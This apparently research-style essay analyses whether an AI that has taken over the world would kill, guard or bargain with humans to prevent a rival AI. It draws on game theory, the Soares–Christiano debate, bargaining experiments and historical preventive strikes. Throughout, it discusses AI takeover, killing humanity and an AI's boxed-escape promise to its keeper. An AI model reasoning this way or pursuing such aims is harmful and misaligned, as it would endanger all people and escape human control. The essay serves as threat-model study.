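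In Powell's model, each side divides its resources between weapons and everything else. During peace, both have to keep paying for weapons. After a war, the winner has nobody left to guard against and can put everything that survives to other uses. If both sides are patient, at least one of them prefers war when

d < m₁ + m₂ + (1 − d)g

Here m₁ and m₂ are the fractions of all resources that the two sides spend on weapons in each round. The last term covers the disadvantage of being on the defensive, where g is one side's chance of winning if it arms for an attack and strikes first, minus its chance if its opponent does so.

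Suppose the entrenched AI spends 0.03 guarding against a rival, the rival spends 0.01 on weapons, and a fight would destroy 0.05. Together they spend 0.04, which is less than a fight would destroy, so peace is possible if g is zero. If g is 0.02, the right side of the inequality rises to 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.059. That is more than 0.05, so at least one of them prefers to fight. Powell classes this as a commitment problem. Both would gain by disarming, but neither can rely on the other to stay disarmed.

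People with no AI of their own could do much less damage than a rival AI, so even a little guarding might use more resources than a war against them. Suppose that killing everyone would use a ten-thousandth of one year's resources and guarding them would use a millionth every year. If the AI values each year at 99% of the one before, guarding them forever is equivalent to using a ten-thousandth of a year's resources at once, the same as killing them. If it values each year at 99.9% of the one before, guarding is equivalent to using ten times as much.

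But this calculation, like Powell's model, holds resources constant. An AI that had recently taken control would probably be expanding fast, and it couldn't reinvest whatever it spent early on. If its resources doubled every year, the same guards would take up half as large a share of them the next year and a quarter as large the year after. Guarding people forever would then be equivalent to spending about twice the first year's amount, or two millionths. Killing them would take 50 times as much.

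### The exchange between Soares and Christiano

Soares's post doesn't estimate the resources needed to kill people or to guard them. Its argument against guarding people is that they would try to evade it, and Soares asks in a footnote, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?"

In the discussion of the post, Christiano replied that the comparison should be quantitative. Killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but people would pose a negligible danger to a very powerful one. Christiano wrote that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of people seriously inconveniencing it to much less than one in a billion.

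Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, suggested that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person. The guards would not need much energy compared with what the person's own body uses, and they could also help run the place where people lived. The AI would already be using the same security everywhere else, so it would only have to make more copies. This addresses Soares's worry about evasion, because a builder who could fool human inspectors would be unlikely to fool several superintelligent ones.

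In the main example, if people have a one-in-a-billion chance of building a rival that grows and takes 0.285 of all resources, the AI's expected loss is about 0.3 billionths of all resources. The guards add a thousandth of a billionth, and Christiano's highest guess for the resources the AI would gain by killing people is one billionth. By sparing people, the AI therefore gives up at most about 1.3 billionths. An AI that cared about people enough to give up two billionths would spare them, but one that didn't care at all would kill them if killing them took fewer resources than sparing them.

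This is why Christiano thinks the main question is whether an AI would care a tiny amount about people. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and societies spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI might also have a tiny preference for people to be dead, in which case it would kill them even if they posed no danger.

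Soares replied that the post was meant only to explain why an AI with no concern for people would kill them, and added an opening sentence to make this clear. Soares treated whether an AI would have any such concern as a separate question and had not thought about it much. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling people, but expected it to build an altered version instead of keeping the originals. Similarly, people who preserved nature might change it to end the suffering of wild animals.

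Soares agreed that it would be wrong to say humanity will die if the AI would actually confine people to the solar system and keep them at a low level of technology, but he thought this outcome unlikely. It is roughly what would happen if the AI only removed people's hardware. Shulman replied that the AI could avoid even these restrictions using few resources. In this exchange, Soares mostly discussed whether an AI would care, and he did not address how many resources guards would require.

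Christiano and Shulman have the better argument about how much harder it would be to guard people than to kill them, at least for an AI that already controls nearly everything. Killing may still be easier, as Soares says, but the difference would be so small that almost any other consideration could outweigh it. The danger of a rival therefore doesn't require an entrenched AI to kill people, though it adds a reason to kill them if the AI has no other reason to keep them alive.

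The weakest part of this reply is the figure of one in a billion. An estimate that small is hard to trust, since nobody knows how little hardware a dangerous AI could run on. If the chance that a rival got past the guards and grew were one in a million, the expected loss would be about 285 billionths, and the AI would need a much stronger reason to spare people. But killing people might not be more reliable. If the attack had a one-in-a-million chance of leaving survivors who later built a rival, it would be no safer than guards with the same chance of failing.

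### How strong the AI is when it decides

Guarding people takes a roughly fixed amount of energy, so the more resources the AI controls, the smaller the share that guarding takes. A human body uses about 100 watts. If guarding each person took the same amount, guarding eight billion people would take 0.8 trillion watts. That is about 4% of the energy the world uses today, but only about two parts in a quadrillion of the sun's output.

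An AI that had just taken over the Earth would notice using 4% of its energy on guards, or 40% if they were ten times less efficient. But that share would fall quickly as the AI expanded. If its energy supply doubled every year, guards that initially used 4% of it would delay its growth by only a few weeks. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would cause a similar delay, more like a month than a year, and that people with views closer to MIRI's would expect hours or days.

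A short delay is nearly harmless to an AI with no competitors, but in a war between AIs, being a few days faster could win one of them a much larger share. Christiano considers this need for speed the most likely reason for an AI to kill everyone, for example by industrializing quickly without regard for the climate. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI would probably gain a decisive lead quickly.

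Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also points to the early period and says that strategies that kill many people might be more effective at taking control. In a comment on Soares's post, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt first guessed that an AI takeover would have a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people. Greenblatt later lowered this to about 20%, with a 40% chance that more than half would die.

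People are probably in more danger while an AI is taking control, or while two AIs are fighting, than after one has become entrenched. If an AI let people live until it controlled the solar system, guarding them would then take so few of its resources that the threat of a rival would give it little reason to start killing them. People who built a rival could make their own position worse, even if the rival was on their side, because the entrenched AI would again need to act quickly and would have a new reason to see people as dangerous.

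### Why paying people might attract more builders

Unlike the other methods, payments reward people for being a threat. The same problem arises in markets where a dominant firm can buy out new competitors. *Entry for Buyout* (Rasmusen, 1988) shows that the prospect of a buyout can make it profitable to enter a market where a newcomer would otherwise lose money. The newcomer can blackmail the dominant firm by threatening to keep prices low.

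In a numerical version of the model, a newcomer would spend 300 on a factory and earn only 299 by competing, so it would ordinarily stay out. But the two firms would earn much more as a monopoly, and splitting the extra profit equally gives the newcomer a buyout price of 712. It therefore builds the factory just to sell it. The dominant firm can't deter it by promising never to buy, because once the factory exists, buying it is more profitable than competing.

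The same could happen with AIs. Suppose that building a rival takes effort that its builders value at 0.03 of all resources, and that they benefit fully from whatever the rival gets. They won't build it if they expect it to fight, because it would then be worth only 0.019 to them, but they will if they expect the entrenched AI to settle by giving it the Nash share of 0.044. An entrenched AI that couldn't commit to refusing such settlements would therefore lead builders to create some of the rivals it had to settle with.

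Heavy defenses can strengthen the rival's bargaining position. In Rasmusen's model, the dominant firm's spare capacity would make competition more destructive and so raise the price of a buyout. Likewise, if an entrenched AI's weapons raised the fraction destroyed in a conflict from 0.05 to 0.20 and the rival's chance of winning stayed the same, the rival's share under Nash's solution would rise from 0.044 to 0.116.

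However, Rasmusen finds that having many potential newcomers can discourage this kind of entry. The dominant firm gains little from buying out the first one if others will follow, so it offers little, and no newcomer wants to enter first. This makes blackmail less profitable, but it also makes each promise not to build less valuable.

For example, suppose 100 groups each have a 0.1% chance of building a rival that would take a 0.285 share. A promise from one group is worth at most about 0.0003 to the entrenched AI, and promises from all 100 are worth at most 0.0285. If payments at that rate led another 100 groups to pose as builders, the entrenched AI would pay twice as much for the same protection. Guards or a ban on chips would cover every group, including any that formed later. Buying promises makes more sense if a single government can speak for everyone and stop anyone who disobeys it.

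### What people could offer

Suppose such a government existed and offered to make sure that nobody built a rival. It could demand at most the resources that its promise saved the AI compared with the best alternative. If the alternative was to post guards who used as much energy as people's bodies do, the promise might be worth roughly everyone's food. If killing people took fewer resources than posting guards, that smaller amount would be the limit, and it would have to cover the land and energy that people used.

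The promise might not save the AI all of its spending on guards, because it would still have to check that people were keeping their word. The present generation also can't promise much on behalf of its descendants. An AI with a policy of ignoring extortion would pay nothing to people who planned to build a rival only to collect payment. It would have a reason to pay only those who would otherwise build one for their own purposes, such as regaining control of the world.

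A share of resources that is tiny for the AI could still be enormous for people. Soares has estimated that a star system is about one part in 10²⁴ of the resources reachable from Earth. By that estimate, a trillionth of those resources would be about a trillion star systems.

Soares nevertheless thinks people have little to bargain with. In a 2022 essay on decision theory, Soares argued that an AI will not share resources out of a general spirit of cooperation, even if its decision theory favors cooperating with similar agents. It will share only if sharing gets it more of what it wants, which requires that people's choices depend on whether the AI will really keep its side of the bargain.

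The essay's main example is an AI that offers half the universe in return for its release from a box. Suppose its keeper thinks there is a 50% chance that it will keep its promise, expects a quarter of the universe on average, and releases it. An AI that intended to cheat would have looked the same to the keeper and also been released, so this AI gains nothing by keeping its promise. It would have a reason to do so only if the keeper could tell honest AIs from dishonest ones. Soares thinks that anyone who understood minds that well could probably build an AI with good goals and wouldn't need the bargain.

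A promise not to build a rival is somewhat different, because people can make it a little at a time. They could refrain from building for only as long as the AI left them alone, without having to know its intentions. This works only while they can still build, and the AI wants to remove that ability. Once they had handed over their chips, they would depend on its goodwill. The AI would probably have less trouble judging people's honesty, since it might be able to scan their brains.

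One reply to the 2022 essay accepted that people couldn't bargain for half the universe but suggested that an AI might well spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on them. Soares had argued that even one star system would be valuable to an AI that wanted paperclips. Before giving up a star system in case people had truly seen through it, a superintelligence could study them until it was almost certain that they hadn't. Reducing the odds to one in 10²⁴ would take about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide.

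Christiano thinks the arguments for cooperation are quite strong when so little is at stake. People would give up far more than a billionth of a universe to survive. If humans controlled the future, they could create AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated humanity, and reward the ones that treated people kindly. An AI that might be in such a test would have a reason to be kind. Soares replies that an AI could tell when it was in the real world, partly because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation people could run.

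People might also offer their work. Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib give the example of an AI that wants to find prime numbers and is better than people at everything. If it is short of chips, it may still pay people to maintain its servers, because doing that job itself would leave fewer chips for finding primes. The trade lasts only until the AI can make a robot that does the job for less than it takes to keep a person alive. Soares similarly objects that a capable enough AI would take people apart and use the atoms to build a better trading partner.

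People's bargaining position is much stronger before any AI is entrenched, when they still have chips, factories and laws to trade. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Salib argues that if AIs are treated as property, those inclined to seek power could only seize it, and favors letting AIs own property and make contracts. An AI that could get some of what it wanted by trading would have less reason to risk a takeover. Once it controlled nearly everything, it wouldn't need people's permission to own property or make contracts, so they could no longer offer it those rights.

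## How people, states and firms have dealt with weaker but rising rivals

The shares in the main example depend on the assumptions that a bargainer's share depends on what it would get without a deal, and that a strong party will strike early at a growing rival if no deal between them would last. Economists have tested the first assumption on students who divide small sums of money. Experiments also provide some evidence on the second, and states and firms have had to decide whether to strike early outside the laboratory.

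### When one bargainer can walk away

Suppose two people take turns proposing how to divide £10, and one of them can leave at any point and collect £3, in which case the other gets nothing. The conventional prediction, from Nash's solution with the £3 as the disagreement point, is that the person who can leave gets £3 plus half of the other £7, or £6.50. Models of alternating offers predict about £5, because the option to leave matters only if it is worth more than the person would get by bargaining. If leaving were worth £7, the first prediction would be £8.50 and the second £7.

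In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared the two predictions in the laboratory and found that the second performed better.

For the two AIs, walking away means fighting. The conventional method gives the rival a share of 0.044, while the rule that did better in the laboratory gives it between 0.019 and 0.069, depending on how much of the disputed resources goes unused during the talks. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the rival's share depends mainly on who loses from delay. It is also evidence against the 0.044 figure, unless the talks could break down into a fight that neither AI chose.

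A later study, Kahn and Murnighan's *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (1993), largely refuted the theory's predictions. It varied several things at once, including the players' patience, the value of leaving and the chance that the talks would suddenly end. The bargaining often wasted money. Players with no option to leave demanded more than the theory predicted, and those who had one seemed to expect this. Still, where the theory predicted a larger difference between two situations, behavior tended to differ more too.

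The excessive demands matter here because the rival has the poor alternative to a deal. It has some room for error, since a rival that should settle for a share of 0.019 can ask for up to 0.05 more before the entrenched AI would rather fight.

### The pull of equal shares

In a second kind of experiment, each person receives a fallback payment if the talks fail. If both are risk-neutral, all the well-known bargaining solutions predict that an extra £1 in your own fallback will raise your share by 50p, and an extra £1 in your opponent's will lower it by 50p.

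In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) found that people responded only about half as much as standard theory predicts to changes in what each side would get if bargaining failed. Experience with the game and somewhat higher stakes made little difference. Risk aversion could not explain the result, but a simple model in which people also care about each other's payoffs could.

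Perhaps people ignore an advantage that they got by luck. *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) reports a second experiment, in which 176 participants at the University of Aberdeen earned their fallbacks by turning strings of letters into numbers, at 15p a string. One member of each pair usually had shorter strings and so earned more. The two then bargained over £10. In some sessions, each named a single demand, and both got what they asked for if the demands totalled no more than £10. In others, they had two minutes to exchange proposals.

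In about a quarter of the pairs, one person had earned a fallback of more than £5 and so would lose money by agreeing to an equal split. The table shows how much the agreed shares responded to the fallbacks, as a percentage of the predicted response.

| | One demand each | Two minutes of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fallback is above £5 | 25% | 68% |
| One fallback is above £5 | 72% | 87% |

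Chance could explain the difference between the last figure and 100%. Equal splits account for much of the pattern. When neither fallback was above £5, equal splits made up 54% of agreements in the sessions with single demands and 42% in the others. When one fallback was above £5, they made up only 5% and 8%, respectively.

The entrenched AI's fallback is 0.931, so the bottom right cell is the relevant one. If two people in that position responded 87% as much as predicted, the weaker would get

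0.5 − 0.87 × (0.931 − 0.019)/2 = 0.10

which is more than the 0.069 that the entrenched AI would concede. This pushes the result far beyond the positions in the experiment, where the stronger person's fallback averaged about 43% of the money. But it suggests that human bargainers would settle near the top of the range, not at 0.044 and certainly not at 0.020.

People sometimes even accept less than they would get without a deal. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer in which, if a pair failed to agree, one person would get about 80% of the money and the other almost nothing. Many pairs still split the money equally. They bargained face to face and had to sign a joint record of their agreement, which may have made it embarrassing to insist on more. In a follow-up, people used their advantage most when they had won it in a game and the instructions made clear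 that using it was acceptable. Even then, the stronger person got less on average than they would have without a deal.

Little of this generosity is likely to carry over to AIs. An AI trained on human writing might learn to prefer equal shares, but one that has already taken nearly everything presumably gives that preference little weight. People who can't discuss what to demand can also settle on an equal split because it is the obvious choice, which may be why it was more common when each person could make only one demand. Two AIs that can exchange as many proposals as they like have less need for an obvious choice.

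The failures to agree may carry over to AIs better. Everyone in the 2017 experiment knew both fallbacks and the amount to be divided, and every pair could gain from a deal. Yet 38% of pairs failed to agree when each person made a single demand, and 20% failed even with two minutes to bargain. Perfectly rational bargainers with no private information should hardly ever fail. If the two AIs had a 20% chance of failing to agree, the rival's expected share would drop from 0.044 to 0.039 and the entrenched AI's from 0.956 to 0.951.

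### An experiment on shifting power

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested whether people attack a rival that is about to become stronger. In the experiment, 72 students played a game based on Fearon's model of preventive war. In each round, one player proposed how to divide a prize of one point, worth $1, and the other accepted or started a "war". A war cost each player 0.2 points, and the winner took the whole prize in that round and every later one. The proposer had a 30% chance of winning a war in the first round and a 70% chance from then on, so the other player was stronger at first and then weaker.

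After each round, the computer randomly continued or ended the game. The chance of another round was 30% for half of the students and 70% for the other half.

The chance of another round should matter a great deal to a player who is strong only in the first. If that chance is 70%, a war at the start is worth 2.13 points to that player on average. Peace is worth only 1.56 even if the proposer gives away the whole first prize, because later offers will be poor, so the player should reject every first offer. If the chance is 30%, war is worth 0.80 points, and a first offer of 0.73 makes peace equally good.

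The students played the game against a series of opponents, then repeated the series. The table shows how often they rejected first-round offers.

| | 30% chance of another round | 70% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second time through | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, second time through | 35% | 61% |

In the first run, students rejected 43% of generous offers (0.7 or more) when the future was long and 24% when it was short, but the longer future made no difference to rejections overall. In the second run, when the students had experience, it made war more common overall too. The gap for generous offers is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap for all offers in the second run is only weak evidence. Repeated dealings usually help people cooperate, but here they made war more likely because the strong player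 expected to be weak in the later rounds.

Neither group came close to the predicted 0% and 100%, partly because proposers with a short future offered too little, 0.63 on average in the second run, and their opponents were right to refuse. But when the future was long, students accepted 39% of offers of 0.7 or more, when they should have accepted none.

An entrenched AI would probably reject fewer deals worth taking and be less easily tempted by one generous payment from a rival about to outgrow it. The students moved toward the theory as they learned the game. Tingley also ran the long-future version with students taking a game theory course. Those who had already heard the lecture on repeated games were about 9 percentage points more likely to reject a first offer, though the sample was too small to rule out that the lecture had no effect.

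The game makes war more attractive to a patient player than the main example does. A war there causes a one-time loss, which hardly matters if the future is long enough, so a very patient player should fight over almost any rise in the opponent's strength. In the main example, a fight destroys 5% of what there is to divide in every later round, so the entrenched AI should tolerate a rise of up to 0.053.

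People also keep promises more often than the theory of commitment problems assumes. *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* reports an experiment in which people often avoided conflict by honoring a settlement that nothing enforced. It would be unwise to expect the same from a rival AI that could raise its share from 0.044 to 0.285 by breaking its word, unless its builders had given it a strong preference for honesty.

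### Attacks on nuclear programs

A state trying to build its first nuclear weapon resembles a young rival AI. It may become much stronger in a few years, and a state that is already powerful may be able to destroy its nuclear facilities before then.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of states without nuclear weapons between 1941 and 2000. Serious consideration included, for example, a leader approving an attack or asking another country to help with one. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, states have targeted such facilities more than a dozen times since 1941. The first was in 1942, when British commandos failed to destroy a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway.

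Most attacks took place during wars that had already started for other reasons, such as the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s and the Gulf War of 1991. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, written in January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two peacetime strikes in seven decades. Israel carried out both, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. (American strikes on Iraqi facilities in 1993 and 1998 presumably count as part of the conflict left over from the Gulf War.)

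States have considered attacking more often than they have done it. Fuhrmann's examples include these:

| Program | Who considered an attack | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| China, early 1960s | United States | No attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Israel, 1967 | Egypt | No attack |
| South Africa, 1970s | Soviet Union | It asked the United States for help and didn't get it |
| Pakistan, 1982 to 1987 | India | India approved a strike and called it off at the last minute |
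| North Korea, 1994 | United States | A deal ended the crisis for a time |

According to Fuhrmann, an attack on a nuclear program is more likely when the two states have a history of violent conflict and when the state with the program has an authoritarian government. Israel had fought both Iraq and Syria, but it had never fought a major war with Algeria. This is partly why it left Algeria's nuclear plants alone, although Algeria was unfriendly to Israel and may have wanted a bomb. It is hard to imagine the United States bombing British facilities in the early 1950s. So a rival's growing strength is not enough to prompt an attack unless the stronger state also fears how the rival will use it.

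It is less clear how far expected losses hold states back. In a 2009 version of their study, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers, who would accept substantial losses if the threat seemed serious enough. Yet in individual cases, leaders did give such reasons for holding back. American officials thought the losses from attacking China and North Korea would be too great. An Indian official feared that other countries would condemn a strike on Pakistan. President George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because it would cause "severe blowback", and Israel then bombed it without him. Perhaps these worries determine the outcome in some close cases but don't explain the overall pattern.

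Many nuclear programs were neither attacked nor offered concessions to stop. Nine states built nuclear weapons after the United States did: the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. Nobody bombed the facilities of any of them before its first weapon was ready. Only North Korea had first signed a formal agreement in which other countries promised it aid for stopping. This count leaves out states that gave up before they had a bomb, some of which may have stopped because of the kind of concessions Spaniel's model describes.

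The record is still some evidence against the view that strong parties regularly attack rising ones. The evidence is weaker because nuclear weapons mostly help a state defend itself and don't let it take everything. Britain's bomb, for example, gave it no prospect of conquering America. A rival AI whose chance of taking over the world was going to rise from 0.02 to 0.30 would endanger the entrenched AI far more than most nuclear programs endangered anyone.

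An entrenched AI would also lack some of the restraints on states. No other power could condemn it or cut off its trade, and it would have no allies to lose. It would still have to weigh the losses from a fight. If the rival's goals differed from its own, it would have at least as much reason to fear the rival as Israel had to fear Iraq in 1981.

### What the strike on Iraq achieved

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a research reactor near Baghdad. France had supplied it for peaceful use, and international inspectors monitored it. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iran had bombed the same reactor the year before and done only minor damage.

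Supporters of the raid believe it kept Saddam Hussein from getting a bomb. It destroyed what most observers considered the center of the Iraqi program, and France then refused to help the program further. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during the Gulf War, personally thanked the Israeli pilots for making that war easier.

Critics reply that the raid made Iraq more determined and more secretive. According to a summary of this research from Harvard's Belfer Center, an attack can drive a weapons program underground and give the rest of the world a false sense of security. The 1991 Gulf War supports the critics on this point. American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites but missed some because the United States didn't know they existed or where they were.

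Both sides could be right, because the raid closed off one route to a bomb but also led Iraq to hide the next one. No one can know how long Iraq would have taken to build a bomb without the raid. That depends on whether it would have used a reactor under inspection to make weapons at all.

An entrenched AI that found people openly building a rival would face the same trade-off. Suppose it could agree to a lasting deal that gave the rival a share of 0.044, or destroy the project at almost no loss to itself. If the builders tried again in secret and succeeded, the new rival would eventually take a share of 0.285. Destroying the project would be better only if the secret attempt had less than about a 15% chance of success.

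Fuhrmann and Kreps note that both Israeli strikes hit programs that depended on a single site whose location was known. A large data center is similar in some ways, since it is expensive, hard to move and easy to spot from the power it uses. But a rival AI might have hidden copies of itself elsewhere, which Iraq couldn't do with its reactor.

### Iran

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran less likely than the news suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. They also doubted that an attack would work. Iran had learned to spread its facilities out, and it might have had more secret enrichment plants like the one it admitted to in 2009. Its own scientists could also rebuild what an attack destroyed.

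In a 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers, Iran accepted limits on its strength in exchange for relief from sanctions. It agreed to limit its enrichment of uranium, give up most of its stockpile and accept close inspection. Inspectors reported that Iran kept to the agreement. The United States left it in May 2018, after a change of president, and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

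Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States bombed three of Iran's main nuclear sites on June 22. One of the conditions from 2012 had changed by then, because Israel and Iran had exchanged direct attacks twice in 2024. American officials' early estimates of how long the program had been delayed ranged from a few months to about two years. International inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium and still hadn't been able to check it in November 2025.

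In this case, the stronger side abandoned the deal while the weaker one was keeping it. A rival AI would take the same risk if it accepted a limit on its growth. Iran had kept its scientists and much of its equipment, so it could respond by starting again. That gave it some leverage, but not enough to restore the payments.

An entrenched AI might be a steadier partner than the United States was, because an AI has no elections. It might also leave a deal more easily, because no European governments would be urging it to stay.

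About seven years passed between the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal and the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, and for most of that time inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran had. Governments could wait, negotiate again and check the program's progress before deciding. An entrenched AI facing a rival that might grow in weeks would have much less time to observe it, and no measure as simple as kilograms of uranium. Both differences favor attacking sooner and on weaker evidence.

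### Firms that buy young competitors

Firms can buy their rivals and shut them down. The economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma studied this practice among drug companies in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021).

An established firm has less reason than a newcomer to develop a competing drug, because some of the new drug's sales would replace sales of the firm's existing drug. Suppose a firm earns 200 from its drug. If a newcomer spends 30 to finish a similar one, the newcomer will earn 70 and the firm's earnings will fall to 100. The project is worth 40 to the newcomer. If the firm bought the project and finished it, it would earn 220 from the two drugs together. That is only 20 more than it earns now, so it wouldn't spend the 30 needed to finish. But it would pay up to 100 to stop the project. Any price between 40 and 100 leaves both better off, and Nash's bargaining solution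 sets it halfway between, at 70.

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma found that an acquired drug project was about 23% less likely to continue if the buyer already had a drug that would compete with it than if the buyer had no such drug. They estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions they studied were made to close a project down. These purchases were especially common just below the size at which deals must be reported to American competition authorities.

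So firms do pay to stop rivals early, though most acquisitions have other purposes. The figures cover only projects that somebody bought, so they don't show how often a threatened firm ignores a newcomer. A purchase is also unusually final in the drug industry, because the buyer gets the patent and the sellers can't legally make the same drug again. People who sold their unfinished AI to an entrenched one would still know how to build another, so the entrenched AI would have to watch them or pay them again.

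In April 2012 Facebook agreed to pay $1 billion for Instagram, a photo-sharing company that had 13 employees and almost no revenue but was growing very fast. In emails that later became public, Mark Zuckerberg discussed the purchase as a way to neutralize a potential competitor. The price was a little less than 1% of Facebook's own value, which was about $104 billion when it went public the next month.

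Investors had just valued Instagram at about $500 million, which is a rough guide to its disagreement point, or what it was worth without a sale. The $1 billion price therefore gave the owners about $500 million more than that. If the two sides split the surplus equally, as Nash's solution implies, Facebook would have been willing to pay up to about $1.5 billion. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would have, so the case is consistent with the theory but doesn't really test it.

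That 1% may not apply to AIs, partly because the sellers were people. A guaranteed $1 billion, shared among a few founders and investors, is worth more to most of them than a small chance of $100 billion. A risk-neutral rival with the same prospects would demand more. Instagram's owners could also trust a court to make Facebook pay, and Facebook could trust it to stop them from taking the app back. Neither AI could rely on a court, so a purchase would work only if they had another way to commit to its terms.

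The American government eventually sued to undo Facebook's 2012 purchase of Instagram. In November 2025 a federal judge, James Boasberg, ruled for Meta, formerly Facebook, because the government had failed to prove that the company still had a monopoly. The ruling relied heavily on competition from YouTube and TikTok, which didn't exist when Facebook bought Instagram. The purchase had removed one young rival but didn't stop another company from building a new one. An entrenched AI would face the same difficulty if it settled with one rival and left other builders free to try.
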